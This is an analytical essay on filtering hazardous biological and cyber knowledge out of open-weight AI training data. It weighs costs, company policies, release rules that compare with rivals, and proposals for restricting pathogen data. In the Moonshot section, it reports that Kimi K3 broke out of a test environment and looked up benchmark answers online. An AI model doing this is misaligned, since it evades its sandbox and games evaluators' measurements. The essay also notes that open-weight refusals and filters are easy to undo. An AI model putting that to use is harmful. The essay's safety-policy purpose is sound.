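Computing is the smallest part of the cost of filtering. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, which would cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. If filtering increased that by 0.83%, the figure O'Brien and colleagues measured in *Deep Ignorance*, it would add about $70,000. The percentage should carry over reasonably well, since gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, and the models in that paper had 6.9 billion. Staff time and test runs would add to the cost. Biderman describes research on filtering as expensive for universities and non-profits, but the amount is small for a company that trains large models.

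The loss of useful knowledge could matter more. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic scored every document in a model's training data for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly. A developer can lower the threshold to remove more harmful knowledge, but that also removes more useful text.

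General tests can easily miss damage that a specialist would notice. After filtering, a model may score as well as before on 57 subjects but be useless for designing a vaccine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an attempt to reduce this trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. Its stated aim, given in the introduction, is a model that can help with biology research but not with making biological weapons, though the two require much of the same knowledge.

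Developers also use biomedical ability to promote their models. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b nearly matched its closed model o3 on realistic health conversations, and suggested that open models could be especially valuable for global health, where money and privacy are often constraints. OpenAI had filtered the data for gpt-oss, so a filtered model can still perform well on medical questions. But that filter had little measurable effect on the model's ability in hazardous biology, and a stricter one might have reduced medical performance more.

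Customers who miss the knowledge a filter removes can switch to another model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred Kimi K3 to every leading US model for building the visible parts of websites. With rivals this close in quality, customers lose little by switching. The clearest case of a filter driving users away is Stable Diffusion 2.0, where user complaints led Stability AI to loosen its filter within weeks.

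That case probably overstates the commercial risk of a biology filter. Pictures of people were central to what Stable Diffusion's users wanted, but most people who use a language model for programming or office work never ask about virology. Drug companies and medical researchers would notice the filter, and they may be valuable customers, but it is unknown how many would leave. A developer might also worry about losing a few points on science benchmarks, which affect how much attention a new open-weight model gets.

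### A dispute over what filtering is worth

In 2026, an Anthropic researcher who works on preventing misuse explained publicly why the company had decided that filtering was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. The researcher acknowledged that filtering has a rare advantage, because neither a user who tricks a model nor a thief who steals its weights can extract dangerous knowledge that the model lacks.

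But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results. The researcher thought better results would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful for science, and doubted the reduction in risk would be worth it. Models can also increasingly look things up, so gaps in their own knowledge matter less. Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, partly because it can update them quickly when someone finds a way around them.

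A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that this account left out most of what outsiders would need to judge it. Anthropic had not explained whether it used a simple list of banned words or a multi-stage filter, or how much harmless knowledge the models had also lost. It was also unclear whether the tests were quizzes or realistic tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. *Deep Ignorance* had found that replacing the removed documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. A company could also give most users a filtered model and give registered biologists a version with the missing knowledge restored.

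The reply's most important point for open-weight models was that Anthropic has alternatives to filtering. It can screen every conversation on its own servers, but a developer that publishes its weights can't make anyone keep a classifier switched on. Anthropic's decision is therefore weak evidence against filtering open-weight models. However, its worries about losing useful biology and about models that can search for what they don't know apply equally to open-weight models.

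The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. *Deep Ignorance* lead author Kyle O'Brien has noted that his team's results and Anthropic's 2025 experiment are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results for gpt-oss, and has called for more open research. In a later post, he warned that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution when it is not one. He expects strict filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. A developer deciding today must therefore weigh a known loss of usefulness against a benefit that even a leading supporter of filtering expects to shrink.

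### Whether filtering drives users to less careful developers

Some people who leave a filtered model will switch to a developer that takes fewer precautions, so filtering could make things worse overall. Filtering can make misuse worse only if the filtering developer is behind its rivals and enough people switch. Even without this risk, a developer in that position has the least to gain from filtering.

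The worry is more serious for closed models. Someone who switches from a company's service to a downloaded model leaves the only party that could have noticed what they were doing, while someone who switches between downloaded models was probably unmonitored already. The new model may refuse fewer requests, but that matters less than it would on a closed service because refusals are easy to remove from open weights.

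Ordinary customers who switch to an unfiltered model can add to the risk indirectly. Hobbyists and companies build software around popular models, which makes those models easier to run and adapt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained attractive to offenders partly because hobbyists had made so many versions of it. Something similar could happen if a virology filter drove a large part of the market to an unfiltered language model, but a filter that hardly anyone outside biology notices is unlikely to move that many people. The argument that users will leave also applies to any safeguard that makes a product less attractive, and it would count against most safeguards if developers accepted it without evidence of how many users actually leave.

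### Release rules that refer to rivals

Many developers have written policies on when a model is safe enough to release. When such a policy compares the new model with rival models, other developers' failure to filter can become a reason not to filter.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in a subject if another leading developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that subject without comparable safeguards. These are OpenAI's two levels of serious danger. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. Before lowering them, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and, to avoid a "race to the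 bottom on safety", keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as other developers become less careful. If a rival has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model, one more such model adds little risk. The requirement to be more protective than the other developer keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful, but it allows OpenAI to come close. If the rival has no filter, even a very weak one meets the requirement. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one would in effect set the standard for all, as the lowest wall does on Hirshleifer's island.

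Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI may since have reconsidered the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the Preparedness Framework to classify the Astra model as Critical for hacking, and linked to the April 2025 version.

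Rivals' behaviour can affect which safeguards OpenAI requires, but it has much less effect on OpenAI's risk thresholds. To decide whether a model counts as High in biology, OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so rivals can't change the comparison by publishing stronger models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses the same 2021 baseline for its second level of biological risk.

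OpenAI used both kinds of comparison when it decided to release gpt-oss. It did not need the clause about rivals, because even the worst-case version of the model stayed below the fixed High threshold. But OpenAI also found that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and that finding depended on what Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had already released. If those companies had effectively filtered hazardous biology out of their models, gpt-oss would have stood out more in biology, and OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to filter it more strictly.

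The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, allows a more limited comparison. A developer can do less testing if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The developer must know the reference model in detail, including its safeguards, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. In practice, the reference model is usually one of the developer's own earlier models. A company could not easily use a careless rival's model to justify its own, because it would rarely know enough about the rival's model, and that model's risks might be unacceptable.

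Anthropic has dealt with the problem by separating what it promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It introduced this separation in February, in version 3.0 of its voluntary safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the separation, with a section of recommendations for industry-wide safety and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the five-developer game, the recommendations describe what Anthropic would like every developer to do, and its own commitments describe what the others can expect of it if they don't.

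*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cautiously welcomes the change. GovAI thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change "as an excuse to weaken their commitments". Both points apply to filtering. A developer damages the trust that an assurance game requires if it promises to filter regardless of what its rivals do, then quietly stops when it loses customers. But if it openly makes its filter conditional on everyone else's, it gives the others a reason to wait too.

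### The ratchet

Rules that compare a new model with existing ones can allow danger to build up in small steps, because each release raises the baseline for the next and the baseline never comes down. Suppose a developer may publish an unfiltered model if its score for help with some harmful task is no more than 5 points above that of the best available model, which currently scores 60. One developer publishes a model that scores 65, a second publishes one at 70, and a third publishes one at 75. If serious harm becomes possible at 75, the three developers have reached that level together, although each could truthfully report that its own release added little.

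A fixed baseline prevents this. If every developer had to compare its model with the original 60, the second release would already have broken the rule. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biology, with 2021 tools as its standard.

But a fixed baseline can make a developer filter a model without improving safety. If a stronger unfiltered rival is already available, filtering burdens the developer and gives biologists a worse tool, but doesn't hinder a misuser who picks the best model.

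These arguments concern different releases. The ratchet argument applies only when a new model would help misusers more than any model already available, whereas filtering is most clearly wasted on a model that would help them less. A rule could therefore require filtering for any model of the first kind, even one that is only slightly more helpful, and exempt the rest. That would keep the help available to misusers from growing, without burdening developers whose models make no difference.

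Such a rule would be hard to apply. The biology scores in OpenAI's gpt-oss study were uncertain by several points, so a developer could honestly describe a 4-point gain as no clear gain, and a series of such gains would add up. A model that doesn't raise the maximum can also do some damage, because it may run on cheaper hardware than the leader or stay available if hosting sites remove the leader. Each additional unfiltered model also makes it less likely that all the others will ever be filtered, which weakens every other developer's reason to filter.

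A developer also has to choose its filter long before it can compare the finished model with rival models. A company that plans to justify its release by that comparison may skip the filter and count on its rivals to catch up by the release date. OpenAI's rivals did catch up while it was assessing gpt-oss. If they hadn't, OpenAI would have had to choose between publishing a model ahead of the others in biology, withholding it, and retraining it on more strictly filtered data. Two companies can also each justify skipping the filter on the grounds that they expect the other to release an unfiltered model.

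## Whether one developer's example changes what others do

The reply from precedent is that filtering a model misusers could easily replace may still be worthwhile if it leads other developers to filter theirs. In the earlier worked example, one leading developer's filter delayed serious harm by four months, or by ten if the other leading developers filtered too. If filtering first makes the others 10 percentage points more likely to follow, that adds 0.6 months to the expected delay. For a developer whose model trails its rivals, this influence is the only benefit, because its own filter doesn't delay harm.

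### How an example could spread

A competitive filtered model shows other companies that filtering is affordable. *Deep Ignorance* showed this for small research models, but a company deciding about its main product also wants to know whether customers will stay, which only a commercial release can show. Such evidence helps persuade developers that take the danger seriously but fear the cost, though not those that don't think filtering is their job.

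The first developer to filter can also save others work by publishing its methods. O'Brien and colleagues described each step of building their filter. But if a developer publishes everything, including a precise list of what to remove, people can use that list to find hazardous material. SecureBio avoids this by giving its lists of dangerous topics directly to developers, but that only helps developers that work with it.

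Some developers would filter if they trusted the others to do the same. In the assurance game with five developers, filtering was worthwhile for a developer only if each of the other four was at least 71% likely to filter. Once one of those four has certainly filtered, the threshold falls to 63% for each of the remaining three, and once two have, it falls to 50% for each of the remaining two. An example therefore helps a little at first and more as others follow, provided outsiders can tell the filtering is real.

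Lawsuits could turn one developer's example into a legal duty for others. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Only one tug company made a practice of fitting radios, but the appeals court still found the tugs at fault, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and available device. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for not filtering even if only one competitor filtered. But the victims of an attack would normally also have to prove that a filter would have prevented it. The developer could defend itself with the same objection raised against filtering alone, that the attacker would have used another model.

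Insurers and large customers don't need that kind of proof. They can ask about filtering before they sign a contract, much as cyber insurers began asking whether a company uses two-step logins. But they are unlikely to insist on a safeguard that no supplier offers, so one developer has to adopt it first. Regulators also find it easier to require a practice that a company has already used successfully.

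### Moonshot AI and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most informative recent example comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. On 23 October it announced a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability ahead of the weights' release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

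Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a much larger amount of later training. Most of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot removed. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training. It traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and to security material in the mid-training data, which a model learns from between pretraining and the final stages. Moonshot removed the security data from both and kept the general coding tasks.

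K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so it presumably keeps whatever K3 learned about hacking during pretraining. The cut limited how much the later training added to that knowledge, so it is not pretraining data filtering in the strict sense.

Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A model passed a task if it ran code of its choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's scores for four models. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives results for three of them on a hacking index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

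| Model | Moonshot's own test | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 41% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% | Not tested |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 57% |

Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks that K3 failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the later training still raised K3's score by 48 points, compared with the 57 it would have gained with the data, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Maier calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests and points out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download.

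The benefit to the public also depends on DeepSeek's model. The cut lowered K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test by 9.5 points, from 90.5% to 81.0%, but a misuser can still turn to DeepSeek's model, which scores 85.7%. The highest score available among these open-weight models therefore fell by only 4.8 points.

Artificial Analysis ranked the two models in the opposite order. If it is right, the released K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than DeepSeek's model even after the cut. In that case, every point the cut removed lowered the group's highest score, but the release still raised that score by 7 points. Artificial Analysis tested K3.1 Pro before the weights came out and had no unfiltered version for comparison, so it could not measure the reduction.

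Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company compared K3.1 Pro with both open and closed models, and said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as organisations checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

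K3.1 Pro's results support the claim that a developer can remove security data and still release a commercially competitive model. It came fourth on Artificial Analysis's general index with 55 points, up from 44 for K3, and Franzen expected it to become the top open-weight model. On a test of coding agents, it scored 67%, compared with 13% for K3. A version with the security data might have scored higher still, and the comparison Maier describes between versions with and without that data covers only hacking.

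### What prompted Moonshot's decision

China's government proposed new export controls a week before the announcement, but the draft is unlikely to have caused Moonshot's decision. According to AsiaOne, it would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, so a company that publishes weights worldwide has good reason to worry about it. But Moonshot removed the data from training, which must have begun well before the draft appeared for a model of this size. Moonshot may still have known what officials were planning.

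Pressure from Washington is a weaker explanation. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. Cutting hacking data does not address either accusation, though it may help Moonshot look responsible.

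Outside testing fits the subject and the timing better. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking abilities in July, after Moonshot launched the model but before it published the weights. UK AISI warned of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models that are getting better at hacking. In August, K3 drew more attention when it broke out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot therefore knew that government testers would examine its next model closely. However, K3 had performed far below the best closed models in the July tests, so Moonshot had no particular reason to conclude from them that it had gone too far.

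Moonshot gives the simplest explanation, which is that its own tests showed hacking ability rising steeply. This explanation is the hardest for outsiders to check, and it doesn't rule out the others. No published account mentions another company's filter as a model for Moonshot's. But Moonshot's reasoning resembles OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, which also rested partly on a comparison with existing models. If Moonshot borrowed anything, it may have been this form of argument rather than the practice of filtering.

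### Who filters what

Developers' own documents allow a rough record of filtering in models with open weights. The table leaves out image models.

| Date | Model and developer | What the developer removed, by its own account | How much detail it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemma, Google | Child abuse material, some personal data, and content that breaks Google's safety policies | General categories |
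| June 2024 | ESM3-open, EvolutionaryScale | Proteins from viruses and from regulated pathogens and toxins | Method and tests |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, Meta | Adult sites, sites with much personal data, and sites Meta ranks as harmful | General categories |
| February 2025 | Evo 2, Arc Institute | Genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Exact scope and tests |
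| April 2025 | Llama 4, Meta | Unspecified | States only that it filtered |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss, OpenAI | Hazardous biological and chemical material, and half of several biology datasets | Partial method and an indirect test |
| August 2025 | *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and partners | Text on hazardous biology | Full method and matched comparisons |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI | Security data from two later stages of training | Stages and one matched comparison |

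The developers that give the most detail about their filters are mostly research groups and makers of biological models. Defining a filter is easier for makers of biological models because protein and genome databases record which organism each entry came from, while web text has no such labels. Commercial developers of general models also have more to lose by describing their training data, given the copyright disputes and competition that Biderman cites. A reader of Meta's or Google's documents can't tell whether the filters removed any virology text.

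There is little record of developers citing earlier filterers, copying their methods or choosing the same subjects, as they would be likely to do if they were imitating one another. OpenAI, EleutherAI and Anthropic all published results on filtering in August 2025, too close together for any of them to be following the others' publications. OpenAI was also reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. More likely, developers were each responding to the growing capabilities of their own models. By mid-2025 the leading companies could no longer easily rule out that their models would help people make biological weapons, and each was looking for safeguards. Moonshot likewise began removing hacking data once its model had become good at hacking.

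Biological models are a better test because two prominent developers set a clear example early. The first version of Evo had already left out the same kinds of virus in early 2024, and ESM3-open did so within months. Epoch AI's survey found documented safeguards of any kind on very few later biological models. Some developers may filter without documenting it, and many biological tools are too narrow to need a filter. Even so, more developers would probably have followed the example within two years if it had strongly influenced them.

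### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried to set a precedent in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged that others could reproduce the work, but hoped to give researchers time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

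OpenAI's decision to withhold the full-sized GPT-2 influenced at least one person. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own copy of the model and announced that he would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, partly because he didn't want to undermine the idea that developers should think before releasing a model. But in August 2019 two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-sized model. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000, and saw the ease of copying GPT-2 as a reason not to withhold it. Salesforce released a slightly larger language model in full the following month.

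The staged release of GPT-2 therefore provided protection for about six months. Its influence on how developers release models is harder to judge. Developers now often publish a risk assessment with a major open model, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss developed directly from its assessment of GPT-2. But OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid service, though it also had commercial reasons to do so. In 2020 Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, which began by building open alternatives to GPT-3 and later ran the *Deep Ignorance* study.

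Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and some mocked the company for it. A company that raises the alarm early risks losing credibility if nothing bad happens. A filtered release carries less of this risk, since people still get the model and the company doesn't have to persuade them that it is dangerous. Competitors who followed the example of staged release would also have had to give up publishing something they had built, whereas those who copy filtering only have to leave out part of the data.

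### The commitments on child abuse images

The effort to keep child sexual abuse images out of training data spread much faster. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding such images through LAION-5B, the index used to train early Stable Diffusion models. By April 2024 Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human had persuaded ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI, to sign principles on the problem. The companies promised to find and remove abuse images in their training data and report confirmed cases to the authorities. They also promised to address the risk of training image, video and audio models on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content.

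In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version of its index. It had removed 2,236 of the more than 5 billion links after comparing the index with lists from child protection organisations.

The law made agreement easier. Possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so a developer that ignores them risks prosecution whatever its rivals do. Nobody has a legitimate use for an image model trained on them, and no company wants customers to know that it kept them. In terms of the five-developer game, each company was better off filtering even if the others didn't, so none had to trust the others to do the same.

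Shared detection lists settled much of the practical question of how to filter abuse images. Organisations such as the IWF keep digital fingerprints of confirmed abuse images, which a computer can compare with a dataset without anyone looking at the pictures. Companies that use the same list remove the same known images, so they also agree on what filtering means. The lists don't catch images that investigators haven't yet found.

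Hazardous biology has neither advantage. Most of the relevant papers are legal, and vaccine researchers need them. There is no agreed list of papers to remove, and two careful experts could produce quite different lists. Governments publish lists of regulated pathogens, which are enough to filter a database of genomes but not to decide what to remove from a virology textbook.

The commitments are also a precedent only among companies that were willing to sign. They couldn't remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 from circulation, and seven months later Thorn found that it was still offenders' favourite base model. The signatures also don't show how well each company keeps its promises.

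### Whether to press for a precedent early

Supporters of filtering disagree about how much effort to spend on precedents while models are still fairly weak. In a 2025 essay, one AI safety researcher considered open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The researcher estimated, with great uncertainty, that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small extra chance of a pandemic like Covid-19. The researcher still thought the releases would probably do more good than harm, because open weights help outside scientists study how to keep later and much more powerful AI systems under human control, and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

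The essay therefore does not recommend that anyone campaign for these releases, or that people mainly worried about losing control of AI campaign against them. It argues that companies releasing such models should at least filter virology out of the training data and publicly support better screening of DNA orders, and that others should press them to do so.

The researcher was not persuaded by people who want to oppose open releases early, while they are still fairly harmless, so that a norm exists when they become dangerous. Campaigners would have to fight big battles for a demand they might only half believe in, and the gain was doubtful and likely small. The researcher also guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish the weights of far more dangerous models anyway.

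This is an argument against withholding early models to establish a norm of not releasing. It doesn't count against an early norm of filtering. The same essay supports filtering models once they reach the dangerous level, so the remaining disagreement is whether developers should start before then.

The best reason to start filtering early is that unfiltered models remain available permanently. If developers wait until a model is clearly dangerous, misusers will still have an unfiltered model that is only slightly weaker. If developers start a year sooner, the best unfiltered model will be a year older. Filtering also takes practice. A company that learns from a weak model that its filter removes too much can loosen the filter, as Stability AI did, without having endangered anyone.

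However, filtering a weak model removes little uplift, so early results may make filtering look pointless. OpenAI's negative result for gpt-oss could discourage developers who don't notice how mild the filter was. Early filtering also makes models slightly less useful to biologists while protecting almost nobody.

A developer may lose few customers if it starts by filtering its small models. Another participant in the discussion of the essay argued that customers would hardly notice missing virology knowledge in a small model, because they often use small models for narrow work such as mathematics and coding. But the example would be less persuasive to other developers, because it wouldn't show that a company can filter its flagship model and keep its customers.

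On balance, the case for starting early is good where filtering takes few resources, but weak if it depends on a public campaign against open models. Moonshot's decision has at least encouraged some people to reconsider the risks of these models. In the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who follow open models closely, asked whether they had been wrong about the hacking risks.

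### Precedents that make things worse

A developer can also set an example that weakens safeguards, most likely by treating a weak filter as enough reason to release a dangerous model. A company that had hesitated to publish a model able to exploit 90% of the flaws in a test might publish a filtered version that exploits 81%, because it can now say that it took precautions. If the company would otherwise have kept the weights private, the filter has increased the risk. There is no sign that Moonshot would have withheld K3.1 Pro, but later developers could use its numbers to justify such a release.

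Moonshot's comparison with closed models could cause more trouble than its filter. Other developers could adopt a rule allowing them to release open weights once a closed model at least as good at hacking has been public for three months. UK AISI put the usual lag of open models behind closed ones on hacking tasks at four to seven months, so a typical open model would pass without any filtering. The rule would restrict only unusually strong models, and only until they were three months behind. It would also permit more dangerous open models as closed models improved.

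A vague claim to have filtered also sets a bad example. If customers and regulators credit Meta's unspecified filter as much as EleutherAI's documented one, other companies have no reason to do the harder work. Moonshot did better by publishing scores with and without the security data. Maier suggests that people could ask other developers, open and closed, for the same comparison. This takes fairly little extra compute when the filter applies to later training, because the company can start both versions from the same base model. Testing a pretraining filter this way would mean training a large model twice, so developers would probably have to make the comparison on smaller models, where the protein study found that the effects of filtering are easy to miss.

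## Proposals to make filtering general

Because one developer's filtering has led few others to filter, several groups have proposed restricting hazardous data or models across the whole field. Some proposals would prevent developers from getting the data, while others would ask or require developers not to train on it. The proposals differ most in whom they bind and in what happens if a capable developer doesn't take part.

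### Biosecurity data levels

The most detailed proposal is *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues published in Science in February 2026. It calls on governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of data on pathogens and leave nearly all other biological data open. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists drew up early safety rules for genetic engineering.

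Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, give the details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They sort data into five biosecurity data levels by how much the data would help an AI model gain dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus spread more easily.

| Level | Data covered, in outline | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
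| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of each use |
| 2 | Data on which species certain animal viruses infect and how they evade detection | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or drugs | Approval for each use, inside a secure system |
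| 4 | Data on altered viruses with enhanced abilities of these kinds, from families that could cause a human pandemic | Screening in advance, inside a secure system |

For the top two levels, scientists would use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system of the kind that already holds health records in England. They would send their code to the data and get back only checked results. The system would also stop them from taking away the raw weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, so nobody could publish such a model. Since no developer outside the system would have the data, the restriction would act as a filter on every open-weight model, whether or not its developer supports filtering.

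Restricting access to hazardous data would also make filters harder to undo. In the protein-model study, researchers restored what a filter had removed for less than $80 of computing, because the missing sequences were public. Without that data, an attacker couldn't retrain the model this way. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such restrictions to reduce concern about open release.

The rules would bind every scientist who produces new pathogen data, including those in private companies, whom many earlier US rules left out. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Access logs, hidden markers in the data and decoy records would help officials trace leaks. If Congress is slow, the National Institutes of Health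 (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, could start by attaching conditions to its grants.

The proposal is much weaker on countries that stay out. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. If one laboratory openly publishes equivalent data, every AI developer in the world can use it. The United States could still achieve a lot by acting first, since it produces most of the data in the higher levels, according to the notes to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast interview with Pannu and Bloomfield.

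### What data controls cannot reach

The proposal covers only new data. In Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*, Bloomfield says it aims to control a small subset of data that doesn't exist yet. Scientists have already published a vast number of viral sequences and papers, and people have copied them into databases and training collections around the world. No rule can recall those copies or remove what existing models learned from them. Bloomfield also thinks regulating biological models directly would be difficult, because they are becoming cheap to build and many groups can build them.

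The proposal also does little about chatbots. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports Pannu's view that the concern is specialised biological models rather than off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. A general language model learns laboratory methods from papers, textbooks and web pages, which the data levels mostly do not cover. Developers would still have to filter that text themselves.

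Even for specialised models, the scheme depends on Bloomfield and colleagues' uncertain assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to become dangerous. But they note that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and multiply. If later models can do this well enough, a developer may need only the huge stock of public sequences, and controls on new measurements would protect much less.

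The blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026) objects that restricting virus data could also slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials might not do so soon enough. Scientists published the first genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, when China had reported only 41 confirmed cases, and vaccine designers started work within days. That sequence would fall under the light rules of level 1, but later measurements of how variants escaped immunity would face much stricter rules unless officials had already declared an exception.

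### Managed access to biological models

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposes controls one step later, on the finished model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides biological models into four levels of risk. A program that predicts which proteins interact is at the lowest level, and a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and corresponding laboratory data is at the highest. The riskier the model, the more its developer should check who is using it. NTI wants only validated users to have access to the models that add to biological risk.

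NTI's scheme binds only developers that adopt it, although NTI also recommends steps for funders and governments. NTI's Yassif says one reason to control access is to keep users from easily removing a model's security features. Managed access rules out publishing the weights of the riskiest models, because a developer can't check the identity of someone who already has a copy. A developer can still combine managed access with filtering by publishing only a filtered version.

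Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose checks on users modelled on the ones banks use against money laundering. They argue that keyword filters, output screening and similar restrictions are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. Filters on training data have the same problem, since a filter based on lists of known pathogens can't recognise a harmful function that biologists haven't discovered. Checking users doesn't require defining every hazard, but it only works while someone controls the servers that run the model.

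Neither scheme addresses developers that publish unfiltered biological models anyway. This gap is serious because very few biological models have documented safeguards, according to Epoch AI.

### Shared filters and confidential lists

A common filter for ordinary text would save each developer the work of building its own. No such filter exists for hazardous biology. Casper and colleagues describe blocking risky websites as common but never standardised, and add that developers often don't document how much they removed. A common filter would also have to cover many languages, because an English keyword list won't catch the same information in Chinese or Russian.

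The organisations that could build one already share some information. SecureBio supplies several developers with lists of dangerous topics. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, arranged an agreement in 2025 for its members to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in safeguards and dangerous capabilities. The agreement doesn't commit them to filter training data.

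A trusted body could maintain a hazard list and send developers a trained classifier instead of the list itself. This would reveal less, but anyone who obtained the classifier could use it to look for the material it was meant to remove. The body would therefore have to limit who receives it. If it trusted only established American and European companies, the Chinese developers that publish many of the strongest open-weight models would not have the classifier.

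Another possibility is to filter hazardous knowledge out of a large public collection of web text and publish the result. Small developers often start from such collections, so they would get filtered data without extra work. However, people could compare the filtered collection with the original to see what was removed, and large companies gather most of their own data, so this would affect them less.

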